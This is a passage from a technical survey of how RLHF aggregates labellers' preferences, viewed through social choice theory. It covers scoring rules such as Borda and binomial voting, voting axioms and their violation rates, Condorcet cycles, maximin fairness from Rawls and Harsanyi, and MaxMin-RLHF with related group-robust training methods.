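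They get around this by letting the guarantee depend on the prior's median, ν. Their rule, binomial voting, takes each ranking of m responses and gives the response in position k one point for every way that m coin flips can produce at least k heads. With four responses, the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1. The gaps are largest in the middle, as they should be under a polarised prior. Binomial voting is the best rule when every response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.

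The winner's expected average utility is guaranteed to be at least ν/2 times the highest possible. Dividing the points by 2^m turns them into probabilities, so a response ranked kth scores the probability of k or more heads in m fair coin tosses. Each draw from the prior is at least ν with probability one half or more, so the kth largest of m draws is at least ν with at least that probability. A response's expected average utility is therefore at least ν times its average score. The mean score across all responses is one half, so the winner scores at least one half and has an expected average utility of at least ν/2. Since no response can have a utility above 1, this is at least ν/2 times the highest possible.

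But choosing a response at random, without looking at the rankings, has the same guarantee. For any profile, the expected average utilities of the m responses have a mean equal to the prior's mean, which is at least ν/2 because at least half of all draws are ν or more. The bound therefore isn't evidence that binomial voting uses the rankings well, although binomial voting does much better than the bound on many profiles. In the a, b, c, d profile it chooses c, which is the best choice under a uniform prior, while the guarantee is only a quarter of c's value. If people value only their favourites, the median and the bound are both 0, and c is worthless.

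Knowing more about the prior improves the guarantee. A developer who knows the three quartiles can use a version of the rule that guarantees a quarter of their sum, which for a uniform prior is 0.375 instead of 0.25. As the number of known quantiles grows, this version approaches the best rule for the prior. For distributions symmetric around one half, a simpler rule that gives one point to each response in the top half of a ranking guarantees one third of the best expected utility. No rule that doesn't use the prior can guarantee more than about 58% of the best expected utility for all such distributions.

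### Between the average and the minimum

The same approach works for criteria that give more weight to people who do badly. Armstrong and Mattei study the power means,

W_p(x) = (mean of u(x)^p over labellers)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean of the labellers' utilities is their average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches their geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the utility of the worst-off labeller.

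The earlier proof relied on the average being a sum with one term for each labeller. A power mean is not such a sum because of its outer exponent, but with many labellers each one has little effect and the criterion is nearly additive. The best rule for large groups is therefore a scoring rule that gives each rank points equal to the expected value of (u^p − 1)/p at that rank, or of ln u when p = 0.

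The minimum needs separate treatment because it depends on only one person. Apesteguia and colleagues find the exact rule, which is generally not a scoring rule, and approximate it with one. Armstrong and Mattei show that the veto rule is best for the minimum when there are many labellers, because the worst-off person is then likely to be someone who ranks the response last. The table gives the points for four responses under a uniform prior, rescaled from 1 to 0.

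| Criterion | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (Borda) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Minimum, approximation by Apesteguia and colleagues | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Veto rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These differences can change the winner. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. Under a uniform prior, A has the higher expected average, 0.55 against 0.50 for B. But in a large group B has the higher geometric mean, about 0.43 against 0.39 for A, because 40% of labellers rank A last. A developer who cares about people who do badly can therefore keep the average over utilities and change the points.

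Armstrong and Mattei tested the optimal points in simulations with 100 voters and 20 alternatives. They rated each rule on a scale from 0, for a random choice, to 1, for the best choice on every profile. None of the standard rules, including Borda, plurality, veto and binomial voting, was close to the best scoring rule for every criterion and distribution.

### How much the choice of rule matters

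The scale from a random choice to the best choice matters because ratios of average utility can make every rule look good. When utilities are independent draws from one distribution, the average utilities of all responses converge to the same value as the number of labellers grows. With four responses, 100 labellers and a uniform prior, the best response has an expected average utility of about 0.53 and a random one has 0.50, a ratio of only 1.06. With 10,000 labellers, the ratio is 1.006.

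This helps to explain why Borda did well in simulations by Boutilier and colleagues, who generated 1,000 random profiles from the uniform prior for each of several group sizes. Borda's mean welfare ratio was well below 1.01 for every group size, and its ratio never exceeded 1.1 on any profile. But under this prior, a random choice also has a ratio close to 1 when the group is large.

Differences between rules are clearer when we measure the share of the gap between a random choice and the best choice that each rule recovers. With many labellers, m responses and a uniform prior, a normal approximation puts this share at √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality. As the number of responses rises from four to ten, Borda's share rises from 89% to 95%, while plurality's falls from 69% to 50%. We can't infer plurality's performance here from its good worst-case result under unit-sum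 utilities.

Boutilier and colleagues also tested rules on real ratings, without assuming that people's preferences are independent. They took the eight most-rated jokes in the Jester dataset and 50,699 people who had rated all eight. They learned the best points for each position from 100 groups of 100 people, then tested several rules on 406 other groups. The learned points dropped sharply after first place and again before last place. Even so, Borda did slightly better than the learned rule, which had overfitted the training groups. Both had mean ratios below 1.009. A rule that gives one point to each of a person's top three jokes was only a little worse, at 1.011.

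These ratios are close to 1 partly because the researchers added 10 to the original ratings, which ran from −10 to 10, to make them non-negative. As in the earlier example with noisy answers, adding a constant shrinks the ratios without changing anyone's preferences. The rules rarely lost much relative to a scale from 0 to 20, which is a weaker result than "within 1% of the optimum" suggests.

### Labellers who are correlated or come in blocs

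In the a, b, c, d profile, 30 labellers use only three of the 24 possible rankings of four responses. The chance of this is below one in 10^23 under a prior in which labellers are independent and every ranking is equally likely. A developer who saw this profile would conclude that the labellers form blocs.

The best choice can stay the same when labellers form blocs. Suppose all members of each group share the same utilities, and the three groups' utilities are independent draws from the uniform prior. Each person's second choice still has an expected utility of 0.60, so c still has the highest expected average. But c's actual average now depends on three draws instead of thousands. Its standard deviation is 0.12, compared with less than 0.004 for 3,000 independent labellers, so c may easily turn out worse than a, b or d.

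The derivation assumes only that a labeller's kth choice has the same expected utility whatever the response is and however everyone else ranks it. Correlation causes problems when it breaks this condition, as in the Pell Grant example, where the poorer students who want the information care far more than the richer students who don't. Suppose those who want it gain 0.9 on average from having it, and everyone else loses 0.1. Including it then has the higher expected average utility whenever more than 10% of users want it. Under a neutral prior, however, majority rule is the optimal average-case rule for two responses, and it would leave the information out even if 45% of users wanted it. This error comes from the neutral prior, which assumes that people on both sides care equally.

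Armstrong and Mattei simulated two departures from the standard assumptions. In the first, some alternatives were better than others for everyone, and the best points began to differ from the formula as these differences in quality grew. In the second, they placed voters and alternatives at random in a space and made utility fall with distance, and the best points often differed greatly from the formula. In one version of this spatial model, Borda did almost as well as the best scoring rule they could find, for the average and the other power means.

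Gonczarowski and colleagues show that a rule that is optimal under the prior can be arbitrarily bad even when the true distribution is almost identical. Suppose the prior makes all utilities uniform between 0 and 0.0001, so that Borda is optimal. If each utility actually has a 1% chance of being 1 instead, Borda still chooses c in the a, b, c, d profile, but each of the other three responses has about 20 times the expected utility of c. The same paper proves that Borda remains nearly optimal if the true distribution is close enough to uniform on the whole interval from 0 to 1.

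### From rankings to pairwise comparisons

These papers all assume that people rank every response, while RLHF usually relies on pairwise comparisons. The result for a uniform prior extends easily to pairwise comparisons, because the Borda rule needs only win rates. If labellers make no errors and all pairs appear equally often, RLHF without a KL limit picks the response with the highest expected average utility under a uniform prior.

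If each labeller instead compares only one pair, then under a uniform prior the winner has an expected utility of 2/3 for that labeller, the loser 1/3, and every response the labeller didn't see 1/2. The best choice is then the response with the most wins minus losses, which is the Borda winner if all responses appear equally often. Other neutral priors change the three numbers but not the best choice. Random errors don't change it either, as long as the winner of a comparison still has a higher expected utility than the loser.

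This result gives only limited support for RLHF because it concerns only the labellers' utilities. A developer collects comparisons from a small group to train a model for a much larger one. If everyone's utilities are independent draws from a known neutral distribution, the labellers' answers carry no information about anyone else, and every response has the same expected utility for the other users. To learn about users from labellers, the developer needs a prior over whole populations, under which people in the same population tend to have similar preferences.

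With such a prior, a scoring rule is still best if the expected utility of a kth choice is the same in every population. But win rates are enough to apply the rule only when its points are evenly spaced. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, X, C and the other half ranks them C, X, A. In a second population, half rank them X, A, C and half rank them C, A, X. Every win rate is 50% in both populations. Under an exponential prior, X has an expected average utility of 0.83 in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, and 1.08 in the second, where half the people rank it first and half rank it last. A developer with this prior needs to ask some labellers to rank at least three responses, because no number of separate, error-free pairwise comparisons from different people would distinguish the two populations.

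## How often do rules break the axioms they can break?

Voting theorists often judge rules by axioms instead of utilities. An axiom is a property that a rule must have on every possible input, so it is a worst-case test that a rule either passes or fails. A rule that violates an axiom on one input in a million fails, just like a rule that violates it on half of them.

RLHF fails several standard axioms, and how often it fails them depends heavily on the axiom and on how labellers disagree. For the same axiom, the failure rate can be zero in one kind of labeller population and nearly 100% in another.

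### Three axioms

Suppose that a rule outputs a ranking of the responses, such as the order of a reward model's scores.

- Pareto optimality: if every labeller prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule ranks it first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule outputs that ranking.

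Pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency do not imply each other. If some responses below a Condorcet winner beat each other in a cycle, pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires the winner to come first. A rule can also always put the Condorcet winner first and still violate pairwise majority consistency by getting the order below it wrong.

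RLHF without a KL limit fails both in the earlier example, where 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority's ranking is A, B, C, but the Borda rule puts B first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with five people choosing a favourite colour, and calls the result counterintuitive. An and Du describe such violations as a flaw that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule.

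But B had the higher average utility under one set of utilities that fits these rankings, and A had the higher average under another. Breaking either majority axiom can therefore help people or hurt them. Breaking Pareto optimality is always a mistake, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x is better on average, for the worst-off, and by any other criterion that counts a gain for everybody as an improvement.

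RLHF satisfies Pareto optimality if the reward model can score each response separately and labellers make no errors. If every labeller prefers response x to response y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response z must also prefer x to z, so x has the higher Borda score. Real reward models can't score each response separately, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them.

### How a linear reward model overrules everybody

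A reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen, so it works from features that many responses share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each labeller also ranks responses by a weighted sum, using their own weights. Weights and features can be negative, unlike in the linear model of distortion. Ge and colleagues note that this setup matches reward models built by training only a final layer on top of a language model's fixed internal features.

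Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting then fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every labeller ranks every response. The same holds for a broad class of other convex loss functions.

The construction uses three responses that lie far apart and a near-copy of each. In the version below, 60% of labellers weight the two features 1 and 3, so they rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other 40% weight the features −1 and 0, so they rank the responses c′, c, b′, b, a′, a.

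| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the reward model scores c higher. Most of the comparisons are between the three clusters, where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each by 60 to 40. The scores that fit these results best put b roughly halfway between a and c. Feature 1 is almost enough to produce these scores by itself, so it gets a weight of 0.22 and feature 2 gets 0.09. At those weights, the small amount of feature 2 in c′ doesn't make up for its lack of feature 1. Only one pair in fifteen records the unanimous preference, and its two members have nearly the same features, so correcting the mistake would reduce accuracy on the other pairs by more than it improved accuracy on this one.

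Here the mistake affects only the two lowest scores, so RLHF without a KL limit would still choose a. But if we reverse all the rankings, the fitted weights change sign and c′ comes first, so the model would write c′ although everyone now prefers c. The axiom does not measure the size of the loss, which is small if labellers' utilities equal their weighted sums. It is about 1% of the gap between the best and worst responses for the majority, and 5% for the minority.

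Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the Pareto result to richer kinds of reward model, so the failure is not limited to linear models.

### A rule that satisfies the axioms

One repair is to fit the scores to each pair's majority answer, which Ge and colleagues show secures pairwise majority consistency. But they prove that no linear rule can be Pareto optimal if it uses only the majority winner of each pair. Sometimes no set of weights produces the majority's ranking, so the rule has to go against some majority, and its input doesn't distinguish a majority of 51% from one of 100%.

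The proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first whenever more than half of labellers do, and a response in first place never loses that place because a labeller ranks it higher. Running the rule requires solving a number of linear programs that grows only with the square of the number of responses.

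A single contrary answer removes the Pareto constraint. If labellers err 1% of the time even on the clearest comparisons, 1,000 people who all prefer c′ to c will give unanimous answers about once in 23,000 attempts. A developer could treat 95% agreement as unanimity, but near-unanimous preferences, unlike unanimous ones, can conflict with each other. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but defend the axiom as a minimum standard because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus.

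### One labeller for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it breaks so many axioms. They assume that developers have exactly one labeller compare each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different labellers may handle different pairs, and their comparisons may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, as long as the reward model can score each response separately.

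When each pair has only one answer, every win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many contests it wins. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests and no other response does, so Borda ranks it first.

The "majority" in this theorem is one person. Suppose a developer samples three labellers from the 60–40 population and gives each a different pair to compare. A wins both of its comparisons in 36% of such datasets, B wins both of its in 40%, and the answers form a cycle in the remaining 24%. RLHF obeys the axiom on all of these datasets but clearly identifies the population's Condorcet winner, A, in only 36% of them.

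The table shows how often A comes first as the developer collects more answers for each pair and fits the reward model either to all the answers or to each pair's majority vote.

| Answers per pair | Fitted to all answers | Fitted to majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 11 | 23% | 57% |
| 101 | 3% | 96% |

With more data, ordinary RLHF disagrees with the majority more often, because it estimates the Borda scores more accurately and B's score is higher. For datasets with several answers per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend using majority votes, a method they call Copeland RLHF. They prove that it satisfies all three axioms when labellers submit complete rankings. This guarantee again requires a separate score for each response. With linear rewards, the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues rules out Pareto optimality.

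How well real datasets meet the assumption depends on their design. Xiao and colleagues argue that a second labeller for every pair would double the cost, and they cite OpenAI's 2022 account of its method, in which a labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs with one answer each, which meets the assumption. But one person's ranking contains no disagreement, so the axioms require only that RLHF reproduce that person's order. Datasets with two responses per prompt also meet the assumption, and there the axioms require even less. Datasets that leave some pairs uncompared do not meet it. Those with several conflicting answers per pair meet it only if the developer takes a majority vote, as many do.

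Even where the assumption holds for each prompt, it describes the reward model's task poorly, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If a thousand labellers each answer one of a thousand similar prompts, the model learns the average of their answers, much as if they had all compared the same pair. Their disagreements again produce intermediate win rates, so the reward model again ranks responses by the Borda rule. The theorem is correct about isolated prompts, but it only weakly explains why RLHF works.

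### Cycles under random preferences

Both majority axioms apply only when majorities are sufficiently consistent. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that, ties aside, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

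The first result assumes an impartial culture, in which each labeller independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. With m responses and at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂m) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

Counting triples gives a rough lower bound on how often cycles occur. If three labellers rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 100 responses contains 33 disjoint triples, and under an impartial culture, whether one is cyclic is independent of the others. The probability of a cycle somewhere in the set is therefore at least about 85%. With nine responses, the same bound is only 16%.

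The number of labellers matters much less. With three responses, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three labellers to 8.8% for a very large group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the theorem as a result about growing numbers of labellers, but it holds even if the number stays at three.

An impartial culture is unrealistic because labellers are as likely to prefer gibberish to a good answer as the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to a Luce model, in which each response has a weight and labellers tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. The same exponential bound holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, but the constants depend on those two numbers and on the number of labellers.

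With weights of 1, 10 and 100, which correspond to utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at β = 4.6, three labellers form a cycle only about once in 14,000 times, compared with once in 18 when the weights are equal. If the whole population labelled the responses, there would be no cycles, because the heavier response wins every majority contest. The cycles in this model come from sparse data, where a few people are asked about a great many responses, and they don't show that the preferences of a large population are cyclic.

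A Condorcet winner can exist even when the other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero as the number of responses, m, grows, but more slowly. For an odd number n of labellers, it falls roughly in proportion to m^(−(n−1)/(n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With three labellers, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability.

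They take these results as a reason to prefer NLHF. NLHF spreads probability over at least three responses when there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, whereas RLHF without a KL limit settles on one. But the results also imply that RLHF breaks axioms less often. It can break Condorcet consistency only when there is a Condorcet winner, so if random preferences over thousands of responses almost never produce one, RLHF almost never breaks this axiom.

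### Measuring cycles in real data

A measured rate of cycles would show whether either model resembles real preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that real cycles exist, but this doesn't tell us how common they are. They also estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses are cyclic. Some divisions may be more common than others in real populations, so the real rate of cycles could differ.

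The number of cycles in a preference dataset depends on which labellers compared which responses, so counting them wouldn't settle the question. The rate is zero if one labeller ranks three responses, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, but it is 25% if three labellers each compare a different pair and the responses are equally good. In the 60–40 population it was 24%, although that population has no majority cycle. To find the population's majorities, a developer needs many answers for the same pair. It takes about 400 answers to put a 55% win rate two standard errors above one half, so the three pairs in one triple may need 1,200. Datasets with one answer per pair can't supply this, and there seems to be no established rate of majority cycles for language-model responses.

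Dong and colleagues study the prediction error of a reward model that represents each response as an embedding, a list of numbers. The model must give equal scores to responses with the same embedding. Its avoidable error has two parts. The first comes from distinctions that the embedding discards. The second, an agreement cost, remains because no set of scores matches all the win rates. In tests on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, finer embeddings reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size.

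This is evidence that real preferences don't fit on a single scale, but an agreement cost can arise without a cycle. The earlier example with P, Q and R has no cycle, yet no Bradley-Terry scores match its win rates.

### Smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between the two criteria. It measures how likely a rule is to violate an axiom after small random changes to an adversary's worst input. Computer scientists developed the method to explain why some algorithms that are very slow in the worst case run quickly in practice. Alipour and Goyal note that social choice theorists have since applied it to axioms that fail in the worst case.

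The method separates failures that depend on a coincidence from those that don't. For example, no deterministic rule can treat all labellers alike, treat two responses alike and still choose between them when the vote is exactly tied. An adversary can create a tie by splitting 1,000 labellers 500 to 500, but if each labeller then has a 50% chance of answering at random, the vote is exactly tied only about 3% of the time, and less often in larger groups.

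RLHF's failure on the 60–40 profile, by contrast, persists under random noise. Suppose the adversary assigns those rankings to 1,000 labellers, and each again has a 50% chance of submitting a random ranking instead. A's expected majorities shrink from 60% to 55%, but A remains the likely Condorcet winner and B the likely Borda winner. RLHF breaks Condorcet consistency about 99% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the group grows. RLHF therefore does almost as badly here under a criterion that lets an adversary choose the starting rankings as it does under the original axiom.

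By contrast, the probability of violating Pareto optimality can fall without the rule getting any better, because the axiom applies only when labellers are unanimous. In the example with c and c′, suppose each of 1,000 labellers has a 1% chance of submitting a random ranking. Somebody will almost certainly rank c above c′, so the axiom applies, and can be violated, less than 1% of the time. The reward model still scores c above c′ against the wishes of about 99.5% of labellers.

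In Alipour and Goyal's comparison with noisy labelling, the adversary chooses everyone's utilities, and each utility then gets an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Labellers who rank responses by these noisy utilities follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

The analogy does not extend to how results are judged. Smoothed analysis normally uses the perturbed input, while distortion uses the original utilities. Alipour and Goyal point out that this difference has little effect on average utility in a large group, because the errors average out, provided that the averages being compared are not close to zero.

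For axioms, the difference remains no matter how large the group is. In the earlier a, b, c, d population, where people value little besides their favourites, c is the Condorcet winner by true preferences, but noisy answers at β = 4.6 stop Borda from choosing it. Borda violates the axiom if we apply it to what people want, but not if we apply it to what they answer. Violating it also greatly improves the outcome, because c is worth almost nothing to anyone.

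### From "can fail" to a probability

Calculating how often a rule breaks an axiom, rather than just whether it can, requires a distribution over populations, and the result is sensitive to that distribution. The table gives the probability that the Borda rule breaks Condorcet consistency with three responses and a very large group of error-free labellers. In the second and third rows, the first bloc's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

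| How labellers differ | No Condorcet winner | Borda breaks Condorcet consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Every ranking equally likely for each labeller | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| One bloc ranks A, B, C and the other B, C, A | 0% | 16.7% |
| One bloc ranks A, B, C and the other C, B, A | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, Borda also breaks pairwise majority consistency 18% of the time. Half of these failures misplace the top response and half misplace the bottom one. They involve near-ties, since with 10,000 labellers a typical majority under an impartial culture is only about 50.4%. The second row is more worrying because Borda fails whenever the first bloc makes up between one half and two thirds of the population, and a developer could easily encounter a majority of that size.

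Copeland and maximal lotteries always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so their failure rate on the Condorcet axiom is zero for every population. RLHF's failure rate depends on the population, and neither the single-labeller theorem nor the results on random rankings show that it is low in practice.

The rate also counts all violations equally. If utilities are independent and uniform, Borda maximizes expected average utility on every profile, so by that standard each violation in the first row is an improvement. A Pareto violation leaves every labeller worse off, so even a rare one is harder to justify.

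## Should the worst case be taken over people rather than populations?

A rule with a distortion of 1 still chooses P in the earlier example with P, Q and R, which gives 30% of people a utility of 0.1 when Q would give everyone 0.6. A developer who wants to protect the 30% can instead take the worst case over people, and choose the policy π whose worst-served group does best:

maximise over π: min over groups g of W_g(π),

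where W_g(π) is the average utility of π for the members of group g. This is the maximin objective.

Maximin protects minorities whose preferences would be outweighed in an average. But the developer has to identify the groups and compare their utilities, and an error in either can let the wrong group determine the model's behavior. Maximin is also unnecessary when the model has information about who is asking and can answer people differently. For example, giving P to the majority and R to the minority yields a utility of 0.9 for everyone.

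### Rawls and Harsanyi

Maximin's place in political philosophy comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they will occupy or how likely each position is. He argues that they would judge each arrangement by its worst position.

The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people behind the veil would maximise expected utility. If they have an equal chance of being anyone, their expected utility is the average utility, so they would choose P in the example.

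Harsanyi also objects that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone with good fortune, such as health or talent. Suppose one person in a group of a thousand values response S at 0.61 and response T at 0.60, while everyone else values S at 0.61 and T at 1. Maximin chooses S, so 999 people lose 0.39 each so that one person gains 0.01.

Rawls defended maximin only for uncertain choices where the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about anything above the guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He also applied it to the basic institutions of a society, and to goods such as income and opportunities instead of utility. A developer can often estimate how large each group is, and users can tolerate a dull summary. Rawls's argument therefore applies best to prompts where a bad answer could seriously harm a few people.

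*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical error in decision theory. On Moehler's reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal chances of being each person to model an ideal of impersonality. If he is right, further results about choice under uncertainty cannot settle which of them a developer should follow.

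The two positions are mathematically close. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies its use of weighted sums with a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. If a social preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, it must be representable as a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. In the example, Q has the highest weighted sum whenever the minority's weight is between 37.5% and 57.1%, although the minority makes up only 30% of people. If the model can randomise, the maximin policy always maximises some weighted sum. Harsanyi's average weights each group by its number of people, whereas maximin's weights depend on who would do badly under the available responses.

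### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply maximin to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. For each group, they compare the policy RLHF produces with a policy trained for that group alone, and score both by the group's own rewards minus the KL penalty. The difference between the two scores is the group's alignment gap.

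The gap arises because the shared reward model fits the average of everyone's answers. Its parameters must differ from those of the group's own reward model by at least

ε · (1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, D is a limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preference distributions, so it is the same for both. In a 70–30 population the factor 1 − η is 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on the alignment gap that likewise rises as the group becomes more distinctive or smaller.

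The theorem shows that RLHF with one reward model can't give every group its ideal policy, but no single policy can do that when groups disagree. In the example, Q gives each group 0.3 less than its favourite does, so a maximin policy has an alignment gap too. The theorem supports modelling groups separately, but it doesn't favour maximin over the average. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise traces the poor treatment of minorities to the averaged objective, and argues that interventions after deployment only address symptoms. It leaves tests on production datasets to future work.

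MaxMin-RLHF has two stages. In the first, the developer decides how many groups to look for and creates a reward model for each. They then assign each labeller to the reward model under which that labeller's answers are most likely, refit each model to the answers of its assigned labellers, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. This stage needs several answers from each labeller, because one comparison reveals little about which group someone belongs to.

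In the second stage, the developer trains one policy for everyone. At each step, the developer computes each group's average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If another group then has the lowest average, the developer adjusts the policy for that group in the next step.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. In their simulated data, 80% of labellers preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With one reward model, RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A short positive review satisfies both groups, so this test involves no real conflict between them.

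They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 simulate labellers from two groups with different tastes. The method sorted all the labellers into the right groups within four rounds. A single reward model got steadily worse at predicting the minority's choices as the imbalance between the groups grew. Its accuracy on those choices fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% at a ratio of ten to one, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's, averaged over three such pairs of groups.

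| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, ratio 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, ratio 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, ratio 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF seems to be with the second row, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning its reward models from equal groups and report only one MaxMin result for each pair. The minority gains about four percentage points in that comparison, whereas it appears to gain 12 over the last row without hurting the majority. Each test used 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one verdict, the standard error is about seven points for a single win rate and about four for an average of three, so a four-point difference could easily be chance.

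### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes, a test that this comparison leaves out. MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the two groups equally only when the minority made up at least about 20%. Below that, the minority's scores fell well short of what the method achieves when it is given everyone's true rewards.

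The cause is a lack of data, because each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. The model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If 1% of labellers supply 1% of the comparisons, the error for that group is about ten times what it would be if the group had supplied as many comparisons as the whole dataset contains. MaxMin-RLHF may then correctly identify the worst-served group and still train the model towards a poor estimate of what that group wants.

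Mukherjee and colleagues keep the maximin objective but fit one layer of reward features to everybody's comparisons, and fit only the weights on those features separately for each group. If both groups care about brevity, for example, the majority's comparisons help the reward model to recognise it, and the minority's are needed only to estimate how much brevity matters to that group.

In their own film-review test, with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems with a 5% minority, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29, out of an achievable 0.42. But on the same problems, plain MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with minorities of 15% (0.32 to 0.28) and 20% (0.30 to 0.27). Sharing features seems to help when a group has too little data of its own and to hurt when it has enough. The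 simulated groups were also designed to share a taste, so these results don't show what happens when a minority has little in common with everyone else.

### The largest loss is not the lowest utility

Another method takes the worst case over groups without fitting reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add a label for the person's group to each prompt and compute the DPO training loss separately for each group. A group's loss is low when the policy's implied scores predict that group's answers well. The method minimises the largest loss by repeatedly increasing the weight on groups whose losses have been high.

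Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on opinion survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the largest loss and raised the lowest accuracy compared with a standard method that ignores groups, and it narrowed the differences between countries. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists them, the two hardest countries to fit were Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China, so giving extra weight to small groups would not have solved the problem.

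The group with the largest training loss may not be the one with the lowest utility. Suppose one group's answers to a question split 60 to 40, and another's split 95 to 5. A model that predicts both splits perfectly has a loss of 0.67 on the first group and 0.20 on the second, because individual answers are harder to predict in a more divided group. The first group has the larger loss even if its members are happy with what the model writes. The model's prediction for the second group could worsen from 95% to about 51% before that group's loss became the largest, and until then a developer who minimizes the largest group loss would have no reason to improve it.

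MaxMin-RLHF also differs in that it trains one policy for everybody. A model that sees the group label can in principle give each group what it wants, so the groups compete only for the model's limited capacity and training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that the worst-case objective may be too conservative. They suggest a parameter that blends it with the average.

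### Comparing one group's utility with another's

Choosing a policy by maximin requires deciding which group is worse off. Adding 0.8 to the minority's utilities in the P, Q, R example changed the maximin choice from Q to P without changing anyone's answers.

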